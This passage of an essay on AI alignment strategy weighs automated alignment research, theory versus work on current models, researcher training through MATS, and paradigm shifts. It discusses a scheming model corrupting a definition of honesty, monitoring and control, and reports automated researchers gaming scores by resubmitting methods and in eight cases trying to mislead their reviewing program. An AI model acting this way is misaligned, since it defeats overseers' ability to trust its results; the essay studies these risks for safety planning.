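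Developments in 2026 support parts of both positions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, who mostly work at universities and other institutions outside the AI companies, were able to give Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 two research projects, with $3,000 of model use for each (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). But they could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. OpenAI has also not released the model behind its mathematical results of October 2026.

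Outsiders can therefore direct capable AI researchers, but not always the best ones. This should matter less to theorists than to people who run large experiments, because proofs need relatively little computing power. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. A theorist could afford that if OpenAI sold access to the model.

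### Whether people can trust the AI researchers

Two commenters objected that AI capable of doing this research might itself be dangerous. One, Haiku, expected the AI assistant to be misaligned, and expected capabilities research to outpace safety research even if both started from the same point. The other, Kabir Kumar, thought the argument assumed that powerful AI would take little initiative. Someone replied that current AI systems do take little initiative, but that reply is weaker now that developers run agents for days at a time, as in both studies of automated research below.

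The harder an AI's work is to check, the more people have to trust the AI. Even a scheming model cannot make a sound proof checker accept an invalid proof, so people can use its proofs if they understand exactly what it has proved. A definition is much easier to corrupt. A scheming model could propose a definition of "honest" that sounds sensible but includes its own deceptive behaviour, and every theorem based on that definition could be correct without showing that the model is honest in the ordinary sense.

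Some work on current models, such as the monitoring and control in Hobbhahn's plan, is therefore needed before people can hand theory over to AI researchers. This makes the two kinds of research partly complementary. If better monitoring raises the chance of having reliable AI researchers from 40% to 50%, the expected value of every theory that depends on them rises by a quarter.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how even honest AI researchers could mislead people. It distinguishes *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem, from *fuzzy* ones, which don't, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future model. People's judgement about fuzzy questions can be systematically wrong, and an AI trained to win their approval will then make the mistakes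 they are least likely to notice.

Combining results is also difficult. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that its next model is scheming, and AI researchers write ten papers that find no sign of it. Each paper is twice as likely to be reassuring if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, the papers would have been just as reassuring about a scheming model. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, even though a reviewer who read any one of the papers by itself would find no mistake.

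Bowkis and colleagues note that other sciences correct such errors by trying again, but a company that deploys a misaligned superintelligence may not be able to. They conclude that people need better ways to train and check AI on fuzzy tasks before handing those tasks to it.

### Alignment research with a score to improve

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the best evidence that AI can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to reduce, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The automated researchers worked on small models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters each.

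For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method and applied it for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program scored the resulting model on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers shared their results before trying again. Each benchmark score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance the method had closed. The program combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

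The leading method for every failure also improved performance on a benchmark the AI had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the automated researchers beat the best human idea for each one in an average of 6.4 hours.

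The comparison favours the AI because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The AI's result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so part of its lead is luck. But model use costs about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human researcher, so an automated researcher can afford to try many ideas.

Chen and colleagues also tested something close to Nesov's central claim. They started each of 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the AI chose its own direction. The human ideas made no difference. This counts against the claim that AI researchers need human direction, at least for problems with a clear score.

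However, every run also began with a literature review, which did seem to matter. On flattery, the AI scored 29.4% with the review and 20.7% without it, though each figure comes from a single run. Of its methods against flattery, 98% built on the same intervention from a 2023 paper. Published research can therefore strongly influence what AI researchers try, even when an extra suggestion adds nothing. This supports both Nesov's view that early work can set their direction and Charbel-Raphaël's worry that it could send most of them the same way.

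In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Both scores cover only the ten failures in the study.

The automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often they resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that their AI was not trying hard to avoid detection, and that their results may not apply to problems nobody can yet measure.

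### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues took the main questions of two AI papers that were not yet published and had an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 spend six days trying to answer each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it has seen before. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

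| | Personas | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Share of model budget used | About a third | About 40% |

Both papers were clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing the software environments on faulty processors, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. They did badly once those hypotheses ran into problems. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests. Then, with about 110 hours left, it argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist.

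The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later identified. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again, which left the papers honest but uninteresting.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. The study's core team also disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. Stronger models may do better, and the team plans to test some. Before the experiments, 9 of 11 colleagues expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't resolve. That did not happen, which is a reason for caution in predicting which obstacles will last.

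Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the choice of model cannot explain why the results were so much better in one than in the other. The software around the model and the human comparisons differed, but the most plausible explanation is that only one task had a score to improve. Researchers developing a general theory rarely have such a score. They also have to recognise when a promising idea has failed and replace it with a better one, which is where these agents were weakest.

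### Proofs and definitions

Mathematics is an important test for agent foundations because a problem can take experts decades to solve and still have an answer that a computer can check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a published result. The true success rate could be higher, since OpenAI published only what it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

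Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in the mathematics papers OpenAI released have a formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI acknowledges that the others may contain mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn papers and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable.

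On October 26, OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. Another is a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI is withholding this 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists examines it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, so outsiders can't yet assess it. Even without that proof, the published work makes it much more plausible that AI could soon prove hard theorems in agent foundations, provided someone states them precisely.

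A formal proof can differ from the explanation that people read. OpenAI released both a paper and Lean code for its solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) finds that the Lean code proves a weaker version of an estimate in that paper. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, Hindustan Times reports. But checking the code does not show that the paper's argument is correct. In alignment, a developer who relied on the written version could believe that a safety guarantee covered cases that the formal proof left out.

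The results provide less evidence about whether AI can choose the right definitions. The Kakeya problem had a precise statement long before OpenAI's model attempted it, but agent foundations researchers still haven't agreed on a definition of a goal, and Lean can't supply one.

Garrabrant and his colleagues could develop logical induction only after they thought of judging the probabilities of unproved statements by whether a trader could exploit them. Once they had stated that criterion precisely, showing that some method meets it was the sort of problem OpenAI's model might solve. Choosing the criterion was arguably the more important contribution.

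Some evidence suggests that AI is beginning to choose its own questions. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the problems in the October release, because the problems were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed these problems itself, and OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this, Infobae reports. Even if the mathematicians are right, posing a new question in an established field is easier than deciding which concepts a new field should use.

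Fast proofs could still help people choose definitions. Suppose a theorist proposes a definition of "goal" that, by a long and unexpected argument, implies that a rock has one. An AI system might find that argument in an afternoon, and the theorist could discard the definition the same day instead of building on it for a year. If half of a ten-year theory consists of working out the consequences of definitions, and AI does that half ten times as fast, the theory takes

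5 + 5/10 = 5.5 years.

A ten-year theory program that spends half its time on proofs would still take at least five years if AI made proofs instant, because people would still need the other half to think of better definitions. AI that is good only at proofs therefore makes theory more practical on medium timelines but leaves it too slow for the shortest ones.

AI also uses results whose authors never planned to hand them off. Scientific American reported that the key step in an earlier result by OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. This is encouraging for anyone with an unfinished theory, since publishing those ideas was enough for the model to use them. It also suggests that *q*₀ may be fairly high for a theory whose main ideas are already in print, in which case another human paper on it would add less.

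### What to do before a handoff

On the evidence so far, AI automates work first where someone can state the problem exactly and check the answer easily. Work on current models and general theory both include some tasks of this kind and some that depend on judgement, so this pattern does not separate one from the other.

| Work | What AI could do in 2026 | What people could do before a handoff |
|---|---|---|
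| Reducing a failure that benchmarks measure | Beat researchers who had one attempt each | Find failures that nobody measures yet and build tests for them |
| Running experiments | Do the engineering for two AI papers | Postpone projects that consist mostly of engineering |
| Proving precise mathematical claims | Produce hundreds of results, some with errors | State conjectures exactly and check that formal versions match |
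| Choosing definitions and abandoning failed ideas | Fail at both open-ended projects | Do this work now and record why ideas failed |
| Judging whether a new model is safe | No reliable way to tell | Develop and test ways to check such judgements |

Jurkovic advised postponing engineering because he expected it to eventually take little effort compared with other work. He made an exception for working demonstrations, which can make an idea more credible to the people who direct the AI. The same reasoning applies to long proofs. A theorist may spend a year proving a technical lemma that an AI system could prove in hours soon afterwards. That year might be better spent on the cases that a good definition must handle, such as the rock.

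Another commenter on Nesov's post reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argued that if AI will soon help with research, the most useful things to have ready are a way to verify an approach and information about whether it can work at all. Both would let people delegate work on a theory without trusting every step, and both would still be useful if the AI systems preferred a different theory.

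For judgements about safety, Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on research questions whose answers are known but too recent for the AI to have learned in training. Researchers could also have non-experts supervise an AI on a problem that experts can grade, to see whether an oversight method lets the non-experts catch mistakes they would otherwise miss. Researchers can run these tests on today's models, and the results would help them decide which parts of alignment research to hand over to AI and when.

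Theorists who leave proofs and engineering to AI are betting on when AI that can do this work will be available outside the AI companies. If they write only definitions and conjectures, and such AI takes ten years to become available, they will have lost ten years of learning from failed proofs. They may also be worse at recognising a good definition, since people often learn what is wrong with a concept by trying to prove something with it. Jurkovic expected a period in which AI agents could carry out research but not manage it, and companies would hire human experts to supervise many agents at once. Those experts would need enough experience to notice when an agent had given up too early or solved the wrong problem.

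## The case that work on current models trains the researchers every scenario needs

Researchers can gain that kind of experience now by working on current models, and it may stay useful longer than anything they build. If a new model makes a researcher's lie detector obsolete, the researcher still knows how to design experiments, tell a real effect from a lucky run and finish a project. The field also gains someone who can teach others, and perhaps some credibility with AI researchers who had never taken alignment seriously.

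The formula for a project's value leaves out these gains because it counts only what happens to the project's result. Ord would class them as self-improvement and growth. If they are large enough, work on current models could be the best preparation for both short and long timelines, and the rule that long timelines favour theory would be wrong.

### Cotra's case for practising on real models

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made an early version of this argument in 2021. She wanted researchers to practise on *narrowly superhuman* models, meaning models that could outperform some group of people at a particular task. Her example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. It had learned from so much text about illness that it could perhaps give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it was trained to imitate what such people write.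 Researchers trying to get its best advice, and to tell whether it was the best the model could give, would face a small version of the problem of supervising an AI that knows more than anyone.

Cotra called her main proposal *sandwiching*, because the model sits between people who know less than it does and people who know more. In one of her examples, people fluent in both English and French train a model to translate. Researchers then try to train an equally good model using supervisors who speak only one of the languages. These supervisors could divide the work, ask the model to explain its choices or get help from other models. The fluent speakers take no part in this second round, so the first model is an independent standard for the second.

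Cotra expected this research to be much easier to join than theory, which she thought was extremely hard to make progress on without a particular kind of taste. Most of the work would be engineering, managing paid raters and solving practical problems, while a lead researcher would decide what to study. She thought a strong generalist with a software background could start contributing after 6 to 12 months of retraining. Experimental papers are also easier for funders and colleagues to assess, which helps junior researchers get good mentoring, and they are more likely to persuade the wider machine-learning community. As AI companies train more models, newcomers have more to do. Cotra thought such projects could take up a constant share of all machine-learning activity, perhaps 1% or 5%.

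Cotra also doubted that each new researcher in a growing field always adds less than the last. When almost nobody works on a subject, newcomers have no mentors, experienced researchers have nobody to hire, and good results have no audience. In 2021 she thought experimental alignment work was still small enough for each new person to add more than the last. This is less plausible now that the field has several hundred people.

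One reader of Cotra's proposal thought there was an 80% chance that solving sandwiching in a way that works across subjects would require a major conceptual advance. The reader compared the problem to writing a contract, where even after centuries of practice, a business owner and a lawyer pooling their knowledge usually do worse than an owner who is also a legal expert. The reader also feared that if human approval were the only test of success, projects would produce models that looked good without being good. Cotra agreed that sandwiching might require new concepts, but thought attempts to solve it could help people find them.

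Both could be right about different projects. When a sandwiching experiment falls short of the fluent speakers' model, the trainees can see that they have failed and ask why. Without such a standard, they may learn to settle for whatever their raters like.

Forethought makes the same argument for work aimed at short timelines. It expects this work to build a research community that could take up other problems if AI arrives late. The community's value would depend on how well its members could do that other work.

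### How much skill has to carry over

Imagine two routes into research for someone who expects to work on general theory eventually. Training on current models takes 2 years to produce an independent researcher, and training directly in theory takes 4. Only a share *c* of the skill from the first route carries over to theory. If transformative AI arrives in *T* years, the first route provides the equivalent of *c*(*T* − 2) years of theoretical research and the second provides *T* − 4. For *T* above 4, the first route is better if

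c > (T − 4)/(T − 2).

| Years until arrival | Training on current models | Training in theory | *c* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1*c* | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4*c* | 2 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 10*c* | 8 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 13*c* | 11 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 23*c* | 21 | 0.91 |

The faster route gives a two-year head start whenever AI arrives. That doubles a person's time in research if AI arrives in 6 years, but adds less than a fifth if it arrives in 15. Over a long career, being slightly worse at the work every year soon outweighs starting two years late.

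Averaging over arrival dates gives a threshold between these extremes. If short, medium and long timelines mean arrival in 3, 10 and 25 years, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the first route provides 10.4 years of research on average and the second 8.7, so *c* must exceed 0.84. Dividing each scenario's contribution by total effort, using the earlier figures of 1, 3 and 10, lowers the threshold to 0.70. With the same adjustment, the threshold is still 0.85 under the longer timelines in the worked example.

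These thresholds assume that researchers never gain the skill they lack. Someone who moves from experiments to theory might need *r* years of retraining and then be as good as anyone else. The comparison is then between *T* − 2 − *r* and *T* − 4, so starting with current models is better whenever *r* is less than two years, however late AI arrives. Long timelines therefore favour direct training in theory only if people who start with current models remain worse at theory for many years or take more than two years to catch up, and nobody has measured whether either is true.

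The thresholds also depend on the trainee doing theory whatever happens. But someone trained on current models could keep working on them if AI seemed close, with full use of their skills. This makes training on current models more attractive to anyone unsure about timelines.

Neither route helps if AI arrives before the training ends. On Greenblatt's figures, someone starting a two-year route now has roughly a one in four chance of finishing after AI has fully automated AI research. For a four-year route, the chance is nearly even. On Ord's figures, the chance of transformative AI within two years is about 7%, assuming his probability rises steadily from today. The training argument therefore applies mainly to medium and long timelines, even though work on current models is usually justified by short ones.

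Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the research training programme MATS, warned newcomers in 2023 about reacting too hastily to short timelines. In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, he says many people who drop everything for research that might pay off before AGI arrives lack the experience to have much effect. He suggests that newcomers write down the probability of AGI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042, make the best plan for each date as if it were certain, and estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe. They would then follow the plan with the highest product of probability and impact.

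Which date a researcher should plan for depends partly on experience. Suppose two people assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to the three dates. A newcomer who estimates impacts of 1, 4 and 8 gets products of 0.3, 1.6 and 2.4, and should plan for 2042. An experienced researcher who estimates 12, 8 and 6 gets 3.6, 3.2 and 1.8, and should plan for 2027. The training argument concerns how useful each plan would be if AI arrived on one of the other dates, which the exercise ignores. The exercise's dates also need updating, since a newcomer looking equally far ahead today would consider roughly 2030, 2035 and 2045.

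Commenters gave two reasons for newcomers to hurry anyway. One thought people overestimate how long it takes to become useful, because a few newcomers had contributed within their first year, though they generally already had a background in AI. Another said a researcher seems to matter more in a field of 300 than in one of 1,500. But later work also counts under the 1/*R* rule, so being early helps only if the work attracts or guides the people who come later.

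### What training programmes have measured

MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for about 12 weeks, and some stay for an extension. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports a 2024 survey of people from the first four MATS programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were doing alignment or control research, and 68% had published alignment research during or after MATS. In the same survey, 78% said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme.

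Only 46% of those alumni replied, so the true share working on alignment could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others were, to about 90%, if all of them were. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* puts the share of alumni working directly on AI safety or security at about 80%, so the lowest estimate is probably much too low.

Other results suggest that the programme introduces many people to research, and that some of them struggle to find work afterwards. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* found that 61% of participants were working full-time on AI safety within five months, but 17% had not found a job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so succeeding. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors thought that 77% of the participants they evaluated could produce a paper for a top conference, and that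 41% could get an offer from an AI safety team. The mentors had helped to train these participants, so their judgements may be generous.

In late 2025, 123 alumni answered another survey, which MATS (2026) analysed by cohort. In the two most recent cohorts, 40% and 33% had published something, compared with 64–100% in earlier ones, probably because earlier alumni had had more time. When MATS asked how the programme had helped them, 32 people chose research or technical skill, the most common answer, while 30 chose a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference.

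The written summary of that survey concludes that connections and credentials matter more than skill, which fits the combined totals but not the ranking of individual answers. Whether connections or skill matter more affects how much of researchers' advantage carries over to a new paradigm, because a reference from a language-model researcher will help someone get a job in the present field but may do little for them after the paradigm changes. The summary also gives the share of respondents at AI safety organisations as 50–80% or more, while the survey's table shows at least 83% in every group. Given these inconsistencies, the survey deserves only light weight.

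None of these results has a comparison group. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 and 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. People who can get through such a selective process would often have done well without MATS. The survey analysis acknowledges that its respondents are unusually engaged and successful, and that their opinions about what helped them are not controlled estimates.

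A fairer test would follow the 63 applicants on the waiting list. In an overview of its selection process, MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. If selection is this uncertain, people just above and just below the cut-off are probably similar, and the difference in their careers would show roughly what the programme adds. The researchers would have to account for anyone on the waiting list who later got a place.

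Even a perfect comparison would provide little evidence about *c*. MATS began in the winter of 2021–22, and all of its alumni have worked during the era of large language models. The paradigm has not changed in that time, so their careers cannot show how well the skills would carry over to a new one.

Averages may also hide most of the benefit. MATS staff thought it plausible that the top one to five people in a programme produce most of its impact. One survey respondent credited the programme with the existence of Apollo Research, which has about 19 technical staff. But Kidd warns that the main benefit of AI safety work, a lower risk of catastrophe, cannot be observed directly in the near term, and that substitute measures such as publications might be highly misleading.

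### Whether the field would switch

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* shows where researchers would be switching from. Adding up the active organisations in its data set gives the following totals.

| Research area | Full-time technical staff |
|---|---|
| Mixed technical research | 190 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Language-model safety | 82 |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 29 |
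| AI security | 21 |
| AI control | 11 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 |
| Interdisciplinary research | 10 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Seven smaller areas | 20 |

The division by area is crude because the count assigns each organisation to a single area. For example, it places all 40 of Anthropic's listed staff under interpretability and puts the four people at the Alignment Research Center in a theory category of their own.

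These numbers make the training argument look strong. If one in twenty people outside agent foundations moved into it, it would gain about 30 researchers. Even if they were half as good at it as people trained in theory from the start, they would add the equivalent of 15 researchers to the present eight. Agent foundations would struggle to grow that quickly if it had to train all its newcomers itself.

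The main reason to doubt this is that hiring and habit could keep the field on its current approach. Of the 126 people who received offers from MATS for summer 2026, 107 had applied to the experimental track and 36 to the theory track. Applicants could choose several tracks, so at least 17 of the 36 had also applied to the experimental track. In a discussion of MATS's rising standards, one participant said approvingly that mentors increasingly care more about the ability to carry out research, generally in machine learning, than about knowledge of AI safety strategy. But if these recruits become the next mentors and choose people like themselves, few researchers may notice when another approach is needed, and fewer will know enough to pursue it.

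The 30 newcomers in the example would also have only eight established researchers to learn from. Work on current models could supply most of the people for a larger theoretical field, but enough researchers have to keep working on theory in the meantime to teach them.

MATS supports many approaches to try to avoid committing the field to one. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd compares the programme to an index fund. He uses 2033 as a central estimate for AGI but takes earlier dates very seriously. He still sees plenty of room for research that would take people decades, partly because AI might eventually do much of the work.

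People could also leave alignment altogether. A reader of Cotra's proposal worried that researchers would prove they could make large models useful and then take jobs building more capable ones. In the 2024 survey, 1.4% of respondents were working on AI capabilities, or about 4% counting two people who answered later. These figures are low, but the alumni who answered may be the ones most committed to safety.

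Safety research also has to keep up with capabilities research. A commenter on the field count estimated that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by 30–40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety. At rates of 35% and 21%, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher would fall to about a third of its present level in ten years. This favours training that can take in many people, as Cotra expected experimental work to do.

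### Whether theory needs different people

A person can be excellent at running experiments and poor at inventing definitions. MATS's scoring for the experimental track gave 50% of the weight to research skills, 28% to machine learning and software engineering together, 15% to soft skills such as communication, and 7% to mathematics. Those weights are reasonable for choosing experimenters, but the people available to switch to theory later were selected with little regard for mathematics, one of the abilities they would need most.

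The mismatch varies by research area. MATS found that mentors in experimental interpretability weighted mathematics and research skill heavily when ranking applicants, while mentors in control and oversight preferred software engineering and soft skills. Interpretability therefore looks like better preparation for theory than control does. One alumnus planned a career that went roughly from interpretability to theory, hoping to learn how to split neural networks into meaningful parts so that research on agent foundations could "start properly". Another described a job on MIRI's agent-foundations team as "prosaic agent foundations".

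People have also moved from theory to work on current models. Christiano was among the best-known theorists when he led a project, published in 2020, that used human feedback to train a language model to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries were better than the ones people had written for their own posts. Cotra thought that a paper of similar scale and quality might have taken another year without him. The career of one unusually able person doesn't show what most researchers could do, but it is evidence against a sharp division between the two kinds of work.

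Some trainees would be better off with neither route at first. One MATS participant thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Another would probably have spent more time learning to code. Time spent on research leaves less time to build other skills, and surveys that measure only what people gained from a programme will miss this.

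### When AI does the engineering

The skills that make current-model work accessible may be the first that AI replaces. MATS divides researchers into *connectors*, who define new lines of research, *iterators*, who develop them through experiments, and *amplifiers*, who help research teams grow. Organisations have wanted iterators most, but The Cognitive Revolution reports that this is beginning to change as AI coding agents make the engineering easier. Agents can already do the engineering for whole AI papers, so a trainee who spends two years mainly learning to run experiments may see that skill lose its value even if the paradigm doesn't change.

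One reply is that the judgement behind an experiment matters more than the code. MATS has weak evidence for this. Across three cohorts, applicants' scores on a standard coding test predicted whether they got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings of their later work. However, mentors rated only the applicants who got in, most of whom had presumably scored well, so coding ability might matter more among people with a wider range of scores.

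AI could also make training faster. If coding agents cut the first route from two years to one, and AI arrives in six years, that route needs a carry-over of only 0.4 to match four years of training in theory. If AI instead helps theorists learn in three years while the first route still takes two, the required carry-over rises to 0.75. Faster training doesn't help, though, if people acquire judgement mainly by doing the work they now leave to agents. A newcomer who has never traced a surprising result back to a mistake in the code may be less likely to doubt what an agent reports, even if they publish sooner.

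## How long today's training methods will last and what research outlives them

Nearly every argument so far assumes that developers will use today's training methods if transformative AI comes soon but may use different ones if it comes late.

### The chance that the paradigm survives

Suppose new paradigms replace old ones at a constant rate *h* per year. The chance that the present paradigm is still dominant after *T* years is then

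e^(−hT).

| Yearly chance of replacement | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 61% | 37% |
| 10% | 74% | 37% | 14% |

Nobody knows *h*, but the age of the paradigm gives a rough idea. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott suggested that something that has lasted *t* years will last at least *T* more with probability *t*/(*t* + *T*), if we have no reason to think we are looking at it at a special moment. Large pretrained language models have been prominent for about six years, since GPT-3. Gott's rule gives them a 67% chance of lasting another 3 years, 38% for 10 and 23% for 20. These figures are close to the 10% row for the first decade. Neural networks have dominated AI for about 14 years, so the rule gives them 82%, 58% and 41% for the same periods, which is close to the 5% row.

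People may disagree about *h* because they mean different things by "paradigm". For example, something could replace pretrained language models long before anything replaces neural networks.

The chance that today's paradigm is still dominant when transformative AI arrives depends heavily on the arrival date. Averaged over Ord's distribution, it is about 46% if *h* is 5% and 31% if *h* is 10%. Using Greenblatt's forecast for the full automation of AI research, it is about 72% and 56%.

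A constant rate leaves out another reason to link early arrival with today's methods, which is that a long wait would be evidence against them. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they are good enough to produce transformative AI. If they are, it has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years. If they aren't, someone has to find a better method first, and the chance is only 20%. If AI does arrive within ten years, the probability that today's methods were good enough is

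(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86.

If ten years pass without it, the probability falls to 27%. At that point a researcher should be much less willing to bet on today's methods, even if companies are still using them.

### Why early arrival might involve new methods

The rate *h* depends on how much research is done, and AI could greatly increase the amount done in a year. Suppose *h* is 5% for each year of research at the normal pace. If research goes twice as fast for two years and ten times as fast in the third, those three years contain 14 years' worth of research. The paradigm has a 50% chance of surviving them, compared with 61% for ten years at the normal pace. Transformative AI that arrives in three years could therefore be less likely to use today's methods than AI that arrives after ten years of research at the normal pace.

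Monitors for current models would still be useful in this scenario, because models like today's would do the research, at least at first. But the monitors may not work on whatever those models invent to replace themselves, so people would also need a theory that applies to both kinds of AI, or would have to trust the models doing the research to develop new safeguards.

A new method could also make AI arrive early. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects *brain-like* AI, which would learn roughly as the human brain does, to do this. He argues that such a method must exist and be fairly simple, because most of the human cortex repeats one basic structure, the genome has little room for complicated instructions, and the same design lets people learn language, do science and run companies. A brain-like system would start with almost no knowledge and work things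 out for itself, whereas language models get most of their abilities by imitating human writing.

Byrnes thinks this system would look unimpressive for a long time, because it would have to learn from scratch what language models copy. But he guesses that once it did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of further research, spread over zero to two calendar years. *AI 2027* assumed millions of person-years for a similar step. Byrnes also expects training to need so little computing power that tens of thousands of groups could do it. Trends in language models would give almost no warning of such a system, and most work on current models would be of little use when it arrived.

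One reader of his argument objected that if language models turn out not to be enough, there is no strong reason to expect something much better within five to ten years, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its central algorithm. Another replied that computing power has only recently become cheap enough to try. This reader roughly estimated that the computation a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. Even so, the reader didn't think such reasons alone justified more than a 25% chance of success within ten years.

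Other readers doubted that the new method would be so different. Several alternatives to the standard design of language models perform about as well, but not much better, which could mean that the exact design matters less than the amount of data and computing power. Someone pointed out that it could also mean the whole approach has a limit. Another reader thought the cortex and language models both build a predictive model of the world, so AGI might be a language model with some parts added. In that case, much of today's alignment research would still apply.

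Byrnes makes a good case that a more efficient way to learn exists. The brain is much weaker evidence of when someone will find it, or how quickly they could then improve it. But the possibility affects which projects to choose. Suppose someone thinks today's methods have only a 5% chance of being good enough to produce transformative AI and that, if they aren't, there is a 30% chance that a new method will produce it within ten years. If transformative AI does arrive in that time, this person should put the chance that it came from today's methods at only about 12%, so short timelines would be a poor reason for them to work on current models.

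Short timelines would also be a poor reason to work on general theory, since there would be little time to finish it. Byrnes instead studies how the brain's reward system makes people care about one another, and how a reinforcement-learning system might come to do the same. This work prepares for one particular successor to today's training methods, so it is very valuable if he has guessed correctly and much less valuable otherwise.

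### Whether language models can become transformative

The best-known critic of language models is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. The industry is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the expectation that these models will reach human-level intelligence. LeCun called that expectation "complete BS" in a lecture reported by Brown University (2026). He was slightly less dismissive two months later, in June, when he said that better language models could be one path forward, but "kind of a slow way" (Observer, *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race*, 2026).

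LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing *world models*, which learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen after an action. A system can then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. The company has raised $1.03 billion, so at least one alternative to language models is now well funded. But LeCun complains that the industry has become a "monoculture", which would slow the replacement of language models.

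*杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes one of LeCun's main arguments for his view that text alone can never produce human-level AI. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, which at about three bytes each is somewhat less than 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 115 terabytes through the optic nerve, at roughly two megabytes a second.

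The comparison shows that text is a small part of what people learn from, but not how much of the rest they need. Most of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, and people who are blind from birth can become excellent scientists. Developers also don't train models on text alone. Many current models learn from images, and reinforcement learning lets them practise tasks with feedback on whether they succeeded.

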